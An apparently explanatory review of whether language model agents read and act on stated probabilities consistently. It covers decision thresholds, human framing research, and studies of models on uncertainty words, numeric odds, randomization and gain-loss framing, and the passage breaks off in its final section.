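# Do language model agents interpret stated probabilities consistently across contexts?

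## What does it mean to treat a stated probability consistently?

A language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time, and a language model agent is a system that uses such a model to choose and carry out actions, such as running software, moving money or calling in a person. Many of these actions depend on how likely something is. For example, an agent that maintains a company's computers might learn that a disk has a 12% chance of failing this month and have to decide whether to pay for a backup. Psychologists have known for decades that people can make different choices when the same probability is worded differently. Whether language model agents do this too matters in practice because one agent may make the same kind of decision thousands of times without anyone checking each one.

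A *stated probability* is one that the model reads in a prompt or a tool output. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model, and a tool output is the text that another program, such as a disk monitor, returns when the agent calls it. An *elicited probability* is one that the model gives when someone asks it how likely an event is.

### Accuracy, reading and action

An agent treats a stated probability consistently if it reads the number the same way and acts on it the same way across contexts. Suppose a disk monitor reports a 12% chance that a disk will fail. The agent reads the figure consistently if it takes "12%" to mean the same degree of likelihood for a disk failure as for a fraudulent payment. It acts consistently if the same number leads it to do the same thing when the same things are at stake. The forecast is accurate if about 12 in every 100 disks given that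 figure go on to fail. That depends on the monitor and the disks, not on the agent, so an agent can treat a forecast consistently or inconsistently regardless of its accuracy.

Weather forecasters have long made a similar distinction. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated the match between forecasts and observed weather from the benefit that decision makers get from the forecasts. (He used "consistency" to mean something else, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment.) Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give an extreme case of consistency without accuracy. A model that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent, because its probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to one, but its answers are useless. Its Brier loss, the squared distance between the probability and what happened (1 or 0), is always 0.25.

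How a model reads a probability is also separate from how it acts on it. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that shifts its probability when only the stakes have changed from one that keeps its probability but picks an action that doesn't follow from it. Either fault can produce the same unnecessary backup, so the final choice alone cannot reveal which one occurred. Experimenters can't observe the reading directly, so they have to infer it from elicited probabilities or from choices made under known stakes. Inferring it from choices requires a benchmark for the right choice at each probability.

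### The decision threshold

That benchmark is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. Let p be the probability of the event. Acting when the event does not happen is a false alarm, and costs 1. Failing to act when it does happen is a miss, and costs r. Correct choices cost nothing extra. The expected cost of acting is then 1 − p, and the expected cost of holding off is rp. Acting is cheaper when

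1 − p < rp, that is, when p > 1/(1 + r).

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, r is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%. When the costs of a miss and a false alarm are given in dollars, the same threshold equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. Yamin and colleagues use this form.

For the disk, say that a backup costs $100 and prevents a $1,000 loss. There are four possible outcomes:

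| | Disk fails | Disk survives |
|---|---|---|
| Back up | $100 | $100 |
| Do not back up | $1,000 | $0 |

Backing up costs $100 whether or not the disk fails. Not backing up costs $1,000 × p on average, where p is the probability of failure, so the agent should back up if p is above 10%. At 12% the expected loss is $120, so it should back up; at 8% the expected loss is $80, so it should not. Since "12% chance of failure" and "88% chance of no failure" describe the same disk, the agent must back up when given either description. Likewise, it must not back up when told either "8% chance of failure" or "92% chance of no failure".

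The formula gives the same 10% if r is right, but r is easy to get wrong. A false alarm wastes $100. A miss leaves the owner $900 worse off than the best available action, because the owner loses $1,000 but would have spent $100 on the backup anyway. So r is 9, and 1/(1 + 9) is 10%. Using the full $1,000 lowers the threshold to 9.1%, and a forecast of 9.5% would then trigger a $100 backup against an expected loss of $95. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which set out the threshold for machine learning, warns that it is easy to measure different costs from different baselines, and gives as an example a published table of bank-lending costs that contains this mistake.

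Elkan also stressed that the right action can be the one suited to the less likely outcome. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, the backup is worth buying for a disk with a 12% chance of failure, even though the disk will most likely survive. An agent that always acts on the more likely outcome would be consistent, but it would skip the backup.

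The disk rule can also be stated in terms of the chance of success. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a model can either carry out its own decision or pass the case to a person. If passing it on costs $100 and a wrong decision costs $1,000, the model should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 90%.

A probability affects a decision only by falling on one side or the other of a threshold. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with automated software testing at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where a failed test means either that a new change broke something or that the test is flaky. Dismissing the failure wastes two developer-hours if the change was at fault, undoing the change wastes one if it wasn't, and asking a person takes fifteen minutes either way. On average, dismissing the failure loses the least time when the probability of a real fault is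 below 12.5%, undoing the change loses the least above 75%, and asking loses the least in between. Estimating 30% when the right figure is 50% therefore doesn't change the action, but estimating 12% instead of 13% does. So two identical actions are weak evidence that the probability was interpreted the same way both times, unless it is close to a threshold.

### Which changes should matter

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman used the term "invariance" for the principle that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. They described two ways to achieve it. A decision maker could convert every version of a problem into one standard form before choosing, or could follow expected cost, since a 12% chance of a $1,000 loss has an expected cost of $120 however the 12% is written. Tversky and Kahneman argued that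 people do neither reliably.

Applied to the disk, with its $100 backup and 10% threshold, the principle sorts changes as follows.

| Change | Example, starting from "12% chance of failure" | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | "88% chance of no failure" | Back up |
| Wording | "12% risk that the drive dies" | Back up |
| Order | "Skip the backup" comes before "back up" in the list of options | Back up |
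| Equivalent format | "0.12", "12 in 100" or "3 in 25" | Back up |
| Stakes | The lost data would cost only $700 to replace | Do not back up |
| Doubt about the source | Only 6% of disks with this forecast have failed in the past | Do not back up |
| Further evidence | A fresh scan lowers the probability to 7% | Do not back up |
| Instructed attitude to risk | The owner tells the agent to accept any risk below 15% | Do not back up |

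Restating a probability as its complement, or changing the wording, order or format, does not change the problem. A typical complement pair, from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), is "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding", which describe the same odds. The other four changes alter the problem, so an agent that ignored them would be making a mistake.

An agent that doubts the source of a probability can look inconsistent from outside even when it isn't. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that an agent's control software should treat messages from tools and people as evidence, weighed by their reliability. On that view, an agent told 12% need not adopt 12% as its own estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, governs how far the estimate should move. But the agent needs a reason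 to discount the stated figure, such as the monitor's track record, and a change in the monitor's phrasing alone doesn't provide one.

Attitude to risk matters because the threshold formula assumes that the owner cares only about average cost. Someone whom a $1,000 loss would ruin may reasonably pay $100 to avoid an 8% chance of it, as people do when they buy insurance, even though the average loss is only $80. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models the same decisions as probability thresholds, bets and error costs. They decline to call differences between these versions irrational, since risk aversion could explain why a model is more cautious about a bet.

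Missing costs are the most common source of confusion. If a prompt gives only a 12% chance of failure, there is no threshold for acting and so no correct action. Yamin and colleagues build such cases by replacing one of the costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. They count a response as correct only if it gives a probability, names the missing cost and makes no decision. A model that chooses without the costs has in effect supplied its own. It may then be sensible for the model to choose differently at a 12% chance of rain and a 12% chance of engine failure, and the difference does not show that it read "12%" in two ways.

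### Why a changed answer is not always an error

Even with the costs fixed, a model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text. At zero the model always takes the most likely piece, and at higher values its answers vary. Yamin and colleagues point out that companies serve their production models at a hidden temperature, so users often can't control it. One backup and one refusal, from a single run of each prompt, therefore prove little. Imel and Qi give the example of a model that reports 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, both for a claim and for its complement. The average reports add up to one, so the wording doesn't affect them, but the sum of an individual pair differs from one by 0.3 on average.

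Researchers usually repeat each prompt and compare how often the model chooses each action. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) ran every prompt 10 times at temperature 1 and scored order consistency as one minus the average gap in choice rates between the two orders of the options. If an agent backs up in nine runs out of ten with one order and in six out of ten with the other, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.7. With only ten runs, a gap that size in a single comparison could easily be luck, but Ge and colleagues found that increasing the number to 50 made little difference to their overall results. They studied 20 models and distinguish conversational models from reasoning models. Developers train conversational models mainly to follow instructions and chat, and these models usually answer directly. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length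 before answering.

A change of wording can carry information. In the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie argue that logically equivalent descriptions can tell a listener different things, because speakers choose their words for a reason. People are more likely to quote a research team's "success rate" when the team impresses them than when it doesn't, even if the figures are identical, so a listener who hears "success" has some reason to think better of the team. Likewise, an engineer who writes that a disk has an "88% chance of no failure" may be hinting that it is better than most. The argument is weaker when the number comes from a monitor that prints every forecast in one fixed format, because nobody chose the words for that particular forecast.

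Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, raises the possibility that some people take a percentage as a minimum. To them, a basketball player who "made 40%" of his shots made at least 40%, while one who "missed 60%" missed at least 60% and so made at most 40%. For the disk, "12% chance of failure" would mean a risk of 12% or more, while "88% chance of no failure" would mean a risk of 12% or less, quite possibly under the 10% threshold. Backing up in one case and not in the other would then be defensible. Tversky and Kahneman had proposed testing such cases by asking whether the decision maker would, on reflection, see the two descriptions as the same problem. Fisher replies that comparing two descriptions side by side is a different task from acting on one of them, and may itself change how a person understands the numbers. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* goes further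 and denies that invariance is a general norm of rational behavior.

These objections apply most strongly to experiments with short, informal prompts. They are much weaker when the prompt specifies that the probability is exact, gives both costs and instructs the agent to minimize expected cost, because the wording then conveys little else. Under those conditions, an experimenter can build a *matched pair*, two prompts that differ only in the feature being tested and should lead to the same decision, and run each many times. If the agent's rate of action differs between the prompts by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the difference is hard to justify. It is a *context effect* if the stated probability is the same in both prompts and the difference comes from the event or its surroundings.

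## Does 70% mean the same thing whatever event it describes?

People often interpret the same probability differently depending on the context. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%-Right?*, gave participants experts' numeric forecasts for various events and asked how certain they felt that each event would happen. Their answers varied with the context even when the forecast was the same. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), in *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, describe one of the scenarios, in which a doctor tells a woman with a blood condition that she has a 30% chance of developing a disease related to malaria on her next trip. Participants were more certain that she would fall ill if they read that the trip was to India than if they read that it was to Hawaii. Context also affected answers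 in other scenarios where people already associated the event with the setting, such as snow in the Colorado mountains.

### Why a fixed number can feel different

The participants may have reasonably used what they already knew about malaria. Someone who knows that it is more common in India than in Hawaii might suspect that the doctor's figure was too low for India or too high for Hawaii. Windschitl and Weber's later experiments suggest that context can also change people's certainty through representativeness (roughly, how well an event fits their picture of the situation), regardless of how common they think the event is.

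Windschitl and Weber explain the effect by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. Rule-based thinking is slow and deliberate, and it treats a 30% chance as the same in any context. Associative thinking is fast and relies on similarity, and people associate malaria more readily with India than with Hawaii. Because the two kinds of thinking are partly independent, a person can know that the odds are the same in both places and still feel that malaria is more likely in India.

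A raffle experiment shows more clearly that how likely an event feels can differ from its known odds, because nobody could doubt where the odds came from. In Windschitl and Wells (1998), *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, participants imagined holding 21 of 88 tickets, a 24% chance of winning. In one version, the five other players held between 12 and 15 tickets each. In the other, a single rival held 52. On a verbal scale from 0 ("impossible") to 10 ("certain"), participants averaged 6.1 when the tickets were evenly spread and 5.3 when they faced the big rival. A separate group answered in percentages, and their averages were almost the same, about 33% and 31%. A later experiment in the series found that people's choices shifted too.

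Asking for a number can therefore hide the effect, because it pushes people towards rule-based thinking. *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* similarly reports that people's prior beliefs affected their nonnumerical estimates more than their numerical ones. The problem is likely to be worse for language models, because a model that reads "30%" can copy the figure when asked for the probability, regardless of how it then uses that figure.

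Flugstad and Windschitl went on to vary the reasons behind a forecast. They asked 126 students to imagine needing surgery on a duct leading to the gall bladder. The doctor listed five factors, either mostly favorable or mostly unfavorable, and then gave a 10% or 20% chance of failure "given all these factors". The forecast already included the reasons, so the reasons should have made no further difference. The students rated their optimism from 1 to 9:

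| Doctor's reasons | 10% chance of failure | 20% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly favorable | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Mostly unfavorable | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The reasons affected optimism more than twice as much as doubling the risk did. Students given favorable reasons and a 20% risk were slightly more optimistic than those given unfavorable reasons and a 10% risk, though that difference could be due to chance. The students who read unfavorable reasons were also more interested in an expensive, inconvenient drug as an alternative to surgery. Interest in a drug is closer to a decision than optimism is, but the students were still rating an imaginary option.

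A number given for comparison tends to push people's reading of a probability away from it, whereas an existing association, such as snow with Colorado, tends to pull the reading closer. Flugstad and Windschitl also describe an experiment in which participants read that 12% of women had a disease, along with the rate for men. Women seemed more vulnerable when the rate for men was 4% than when it was 20%. Both effects could influence an agent reading a disk monitor's report, since a 12% failure forecast for an old disk may appear in a list of healthier disks at 4%.

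### Low numbers and severe outcomes

*Context affects the interpretation of low but not high numerical probabilities* (Bilgin and Brenner, 2013) reports five experiments in which the perceived base rate influenced how people interpreted low probabilities more than how they interpreted high ones. The perceived base rate is how common people think an event is in the relevant group, before they consider the particular case. It should have had no further influence, because the forecasts were posterior probabilities, which already combined the base rate with the evidence about the case.

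Their explanation is that a low probability can be read in two ways. A 10% chance of snow can suggest that it might snow or that it probably won't. People use the base rate to choose one reading, then look for support for it. In a snowy place they consider how it might snow, and in a warm place how it might not. A 70% chance of snow already suggests snow, so the base rate has less effect on how people read it. If models behave similarly, the worst cases for agents will be rare failures, frauds and side effects, where the probabilities are low and the threshold for acting is often low too.

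Researchers describe the direction of numbers somewhat differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* argues that a "70% chance" of the weather pattern El Niño draws attention to it happening, both because 70% is high and because the statement is explicitly about it happening. By that argument, a "10% chance of snow" also points towards snow, though less strongly. Words can be much clearer about direction. "Possible" points towards an event and "doubtful" points away from it, even when a speaker means the same probability by both.

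This helps explain why people read "unlikely" more pessimistically than an equivalent low number. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". People more often described outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range when the expression began with "unlikely" than when the number stood alone or came first. A tool that prints "unlikely (20%)" may therefore give a human reader a different impression from one that prints "20% (unlikely)".

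The severity of an outcome can also affect how people express its likelihood. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 363 weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia. The forecasters read the numerical likelihood of an impact, such as flood damage, and chose a cell in a standard warning grid. The rows stand for likelihood, from very low to high, and the columns for severity. Since severity had its own columns, it should not have affected the choice of row. Overall, forecasters still chose higher rows for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated likelihood.

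The results varied by country. In the pilot study, the effect appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the main study, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia. When Liefgreen and colleagues used the forecasters' own severity ratings instead of the intended ones, severity was positively correlated with likelihood in every country. That makes the effect look more general, but forecasters who tend to choose high cells overall would contribute to this correlation.

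Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that forecasters exaggerate likelihood because underestimating a disaster does more harm than overestimating it. That is a good reason to act at a lower probability, but not to report a higher one. If a disk monitor raised an 8% forecast to 12% because the data were valuable, an agent using the 10% threshold from the previous section would pay for a backup that wasn't worth its price, because the severity of the loss would be counted in both the forecast and the threshold.

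### How models read words of uncertainty

Most research on how models interpret probability language has used words, not numbers. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3. The models are now old, none is a reasoning model, and they answered directly with a number. They read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely that it will rain today" and rated how likely Sonia thought it was, from 0 to 100. On statements that nobody could check, such as a claim that someone's boss has two pets, and across 14 expressions like "unlikely", seven of the ten models matched the typical human answers better than the average person in a group of 94 did.

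The models did worse on statements they could check against their own knowledge. Belem and colleagues wrote true and false statements from easy trivia questions and attached the same expressions of uncertainty to both. Across six of the models, the average answer was 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, and the gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". People also showed a gap, but it was much smaller. The models' gap persisted in GPT-4o, GPT-4 and ChatGPT when the researchers allowed for random variation in the answers, and it also appeared in nine of the ten models on 400 further statements from school science questions.

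The question was what Sonia thought, and the truth of the statement has no bearing on what she means by "likely", even if a model has reason to doubt her. Belem and colleagues show how the same confusion can affect ordinary writing. They asked ChatGPT for headlines on two passages with the same structure, each saying that scientists considered something "probable". The climate change headline said that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver, while the vaccine headline said that a study "suggests" a "possible" link to autism. An agent that summarizes forecasts this way presents its own opinion as someone else's, though many readers will prefer the vaccine headline to a more faithful one.

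Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026) tested newer models in August 2026, but did not attach the expressions to events. They asked 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert each of 11 expressions into a number from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times with only a number and ten times with a number and a short explanation. The paper does not give a reasoning setting for the newer models, so some of these may have reasoned privately before answering.

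The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and largely agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most, both from people and from each other, on "possible". Their average for it was about 51, against about 37 in a benchmark that combines 20 human studies. People also disagree about this word, with some taking it to mean a probability near zero and others one near 50%. Human readings of more ordinary words vary too. In *Verbal probabilities*, people's interpretations of "roughly even chance" matched official guidelines almost perfectly, while those of "likely" and "unlikely" matched less well.

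Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more consistent, with some odd exceptions. The small model GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% or 90%. In one run, GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur naturally. Several stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent about "possible". These comparisons don't isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning, because the prompt listed the number before the explanation. A model that answered in that order without reasoning first had chosen its number before explaining it.

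Petridis and colleagues used a round-trip test to check whether the models use such words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a word or short phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that description stood for. They sampled 30 numbers per model and repeated each round trip five times. The error is the distance between the first number and the last.

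| Model or strategy | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Always answering 50 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited set of words. If its words stand for k evenly spaced numbers, each word covers a range of 100/k points, and the average distance from the middle of that range is a quarter of its width, or 25/k. GPT-5.5 gave 15 different final numbers, so about 1.7 points of its 4.5-point error come from the limited vocabulary and the other 2.8 from inconsistency. If an agent records a 12% forecast as "unlikely" in its notes and later turns the word back into a number, an error of 4.5 points is enough to take the forecast below the 10% threshold. The agent can avoid this error by recording the number instead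 of the word.

### Odds in the prompt and choices in the output

Numbers remove the vagueness of words, but a model's output may still not reflect the odds in its prompt. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested this with sentences about drawing a marble from a bag. If the bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, they argue, the model should give "blue" and "red" nearly equal probability as the next word. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. The researchers measured only next-word probabilities, so the 12 models they tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, had no chance to reason first.

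None of the models came close to matching the odds. On the researchers' measure of distance, where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-3.5 did best on the marble problems, scoring 0.30, and GPT-4o scored 0.40. A crude rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous color did better, scoring 0.15. The models erred mostly by putting too much probability on one option. Training models to follow instructions seems to contribute, since versions without it spread their probabilities more widely.

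Irrelevant features of the prompt also affected the models' answers. When the prompt mentioned purple marbles before white ones, GPT-4o-mini favored purple for all 100 pairs of numbers that Lovering and colleagues tried, even when there were more white marbles. When white came first, the model tended to favor the more numerous color. Errors were also related to how often the numbers occur in ordinary text, though not uniformly. On the marble problems, a large difference in frequency between the two numbers was associated with worse results in models without instruction training and better results in the GPT models.

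Lovering and colleagues also put the same numbers into stories about other events, such as lightning striking one of 17 spruces or 99 cedars. GPT-4o scored worse on these stories (0.57) than on marbles (0.40). The gap suggests a context effect but doesn't isolate one, because the stories also have different sentence structures, and the GPT models gave more of their probability to words other than the two options, which worsens the score by itself.

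In *Failure to Mix* (November 2025), Yang and Zhang instructed newer models more directly, telling each to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise. They ran the prompt 100 times for each value of p. When p was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, answered "1" in only 2% of runs. Its rate of "1" answers stayed near zero for p below 50% and near 100% for p above 50%, even at the highest temperature setting. Seven other models showed the same jump.

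A model can work out the right probability and still fail to choose at that rate, so these models did not necessarily misread 45% as 0%. In a further experiment, Yang and Zhang asked models which of two nearly identical genes, A or B, a fragment of genetic material should count towards. Earlier fragments had matched A 1,000 times and B 1,500 times, and the final tally was supposed to reflect the true activity of the two genes. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoned in their answers that they should choose A 40% of the time, but almost never chose it.

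A model told to answer A 40% of the time can't do that in a single answer, and it can't see its answers from other runs. When Yang and Zhang asked for several answers in one response, later answers tended to compensate for earlier ones. With the probability of a "1" set at 15% and ten answers per response, most of the models usually gave exactly one "1", while true random draws would often give none or several. When asked to write code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced programs that randomized correctly. So an agent with access to a random number generator can avoid the problem if it recognizes that it needs one.

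Randomness is useful for tasks such as spreading recommendations among equally good restaurants, one of Lovering and colleagues' examples, but it makes guesses about a single outcome less accurate. If 70% of the marbles in a bag are red and the rest are purple, always guessing red is right 70% of the time. Randomly guessing red 70% of the time and purple 30% of the time is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Someone who read the probabilities accurately and wanted to guess correctly would therefore strongly prefer red when the bag holds one extra red marble, as GPT-4o does. The smaller version of GPT-4o prefers purple even when there are fewer purple marbles, which is much harder to defend.

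Most decisions an agent bases on a forecast should also switch at a threshold, but that threshold is usually not 50%. Yang and Zhang's prompts include no consequences that would move it away from 50%. Their results do show that a small difference in a stated probability can greatly change a model's choices. When "sun" and "moon" were equally likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" 98% of the time. When the probability of "sun" was lowered to 49%, it never chose "sun". The stated probability overrode the model's preference for a word, but the task was artificial, and the probabilities were the whole instruction.

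### The missing test on models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a version of Windschitl and Weber's experiment with language models. Such a test would give a model the same numeric forecast for events that differ in how expected they are, then measure its certainty or its choices. Belem and colleagues varied the statement but used uncertainty words instead of numbers. They also mention an earlier comparison of such words across four contexts in English and Chinese. Petridis and colleagues did not include events, and the experiments on numbers tested whether models reproduce odds, not how they interpret a forecast. Some later work replaces the numbers in gambles with uncertainty words, which is also a different test.

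The existing results could support either answer. If a model's own knowledge changes how it interprets "likely", it might also change how the model treats "30%". But a number leaves much less room for interpretation, and Flugstad and Windschitl note that context may affect people's reading of numbers less than of words. Models that can state the right probability for the gene problem might also reason well enough not to be swayed by an association between malaria and India. An experiment could answer the question using matched pairs with the same forecast and costs but different events, provided that it includes low probabilities and records what the model does as well as the number it gives.

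## Does advice change when a chance of success is restated as a chance of failure?

Researchers have barely tested whether models treat "30%" alike for different events, but several groups have tested how models respond when the same event is described in terms of failure instead of success. Their experiments build on a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined that a disease threatened to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One would save 200 people. The other had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. About three-quarters chose to save the 200. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the gamble.

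Psychologists call this rewording *gain-loss framing* because it describes the same outcomes as either gains or losses. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups apparently faced the same choice. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so either preference is reasonable on its own. It is much harder to justify preferring the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

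### Are the two descriptions really equivalent?

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that the two descriptions may not be equivalent to readers. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. Saving at least 200 people is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average, and letting at least 400 die is worse than a gamble in which 400 die on average. Someone who reads the numbers as minimums should therefore choose as most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants did, taking the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

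To check, Mandel gave participants a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and then asked what "200" or "400" had meant to them. 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least". In another version, the sure option also said what would happen to everyone else, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Only 24% answered "at least" in that version, and the wording no longer affected participants' choices.

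Participants explained their reading after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. Later experiments also weaken the claim that a full description removes the effect. DeKay and Dou (2024) studied 81 variants of such problems in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. They note that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention only good outcomes, only bad ones or both. But a follow-up, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026), still found framing effects with complete descriptions. According to FORRT, a database of replications, the follow-up had 1,697 participants, 477 of whom chose between completely described options. Incomplete wording seems to explain only part of the effect in people.

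Mandel's objection is weaker for "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of not succeeding", because succeeding and not succeeding cover every possibility, whereas "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400. Fisher (2017) points out that framing effects also occur with pairs like this, such as the chances of surviving an operation and of dying during it.

The objection still partly applies, because some people may also read percentages as minimums, as in the basketball example. But Mandel's evidence is about numbers of people and may not carry over to percentages. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* notes that framing effects can change when a problem gives proportions instead of absolute numbers. A prompt can avoid the ambiguity by giving both the success and failure percentages or describing the probability as exact.

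### Advice on 240 serious decisions

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026) used 240 scenarios in which someone is considering a serious step, with 60 each on healthcare, finance, education or careers, and law or consumer rights. In one, a person is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A neutral version gives the "estimated probability of a positive outcome". Each scenario had these three versions at four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), for a total of 2,880 prompts.

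Seven models received each prompt in a separate query. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk of the step and their own confidence from 1 to 5, and briefly explain the answer. The seven included the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the conversational models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The paper does not report reasoning settings. None of the seven was among the strongest models available in December 2026.

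Models gave different recommendations for the gain and loss versions of the same scenario and probability in 2,153 of 6,644 complete comparisons (32.4%). They switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 comparisons (0.63%). The other 2,111 changes (98%) were to or from "uncertain".

| Model | Any change in recommendation | Direct yes-no reversal | Increase in risk rating with loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
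| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.115 |

When the advice changed, the loss wording usually moved it one step towards refusal. In 1,301 comparisons, the model answered "uncertain" to the gain version and "no" to the loss version. In another 681, it answered "yes" to the gain version and "uncertain" to the loss version. Together these account for 92% of the changes. A single step can matter if an agent passes uncertain cases to a person. Someone would review the startup investment with the gain wording, but the agent might turn it down without review with the loss wording.

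In the disease problem, loss wording had the opposite effect and made people more willing to gamble, probably because both programs involved deaths and the gamble offered a chance of avoiding them. In the advice prompts, the loss wording describes only the risky step, which makes that step look worse. People show a similar pattern with medical treatments. *Numbers do not add up* describes research in which people favored surgery, the riskier treatment, more when its outcomes were described as lives saved.

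Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.285 points on average. The increase shrank as the chance of success rose, from 0.535 points at 20% to 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%. The size of the number in the prompt can't explain this alone. Bilgin and Brenner suggest that, for people, low numbers are easier to read in two ways. If that were the only cause here, the increases at 20% and 80% success should be about equal, because in both cases one version of the prompt contains "20%" and the other "80%". Human choices seem to follow a different curve. *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect* (DeKay and Garge, 2023) reports evidence for an inverted U, with framing mattering most at middling probabilities.

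The models' confidence followed the printed number more closely. They were 0.794 points more confident when a 20% chance of success was restated as an 80% chance of failure, and 0.138 points less confident when an 80% chance of success was restated as a 20% chance of failure. A high number may make it easier for the models to commit to an answer.

Since a model's ratings of its own advice may not match how the advice comes across, three annotators rated 140 pairs of responses without being told the model or the wording. On average, they rated the responses to loss wording as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and guiding the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). Their ratings of how certain the responses sounded did not differ reliably. The annotators agreed only moderately, and a response that repeated "40% chance of failure" could have revealed the wording.

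Random variation explains only a small part of the changes. The researchers rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3%. When both versions were rewritten into one identical sentence, the changes fell to 6.7%, about the level of repeated runs. Results for individual models were less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of the conversational pairs, compared with 32.6% in the main experiment. The table is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of which models are most prone to it.

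### Sure things, gambles and extra information

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six older models on choices like the disease problem. The models answered directly, with Gemini's optional reasoning switched off. The four scenarios involved an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each had a safe option that kept a third of what was at risk and a risky option that kept either everything or nothing. In two scenarios, the risky option had a 1-in-3 chance of success. In the other two, the chance was unknown but between 10% and 50%. Each scenario appeared in both gain and loss wording, and the models made 11,519 choices in all.

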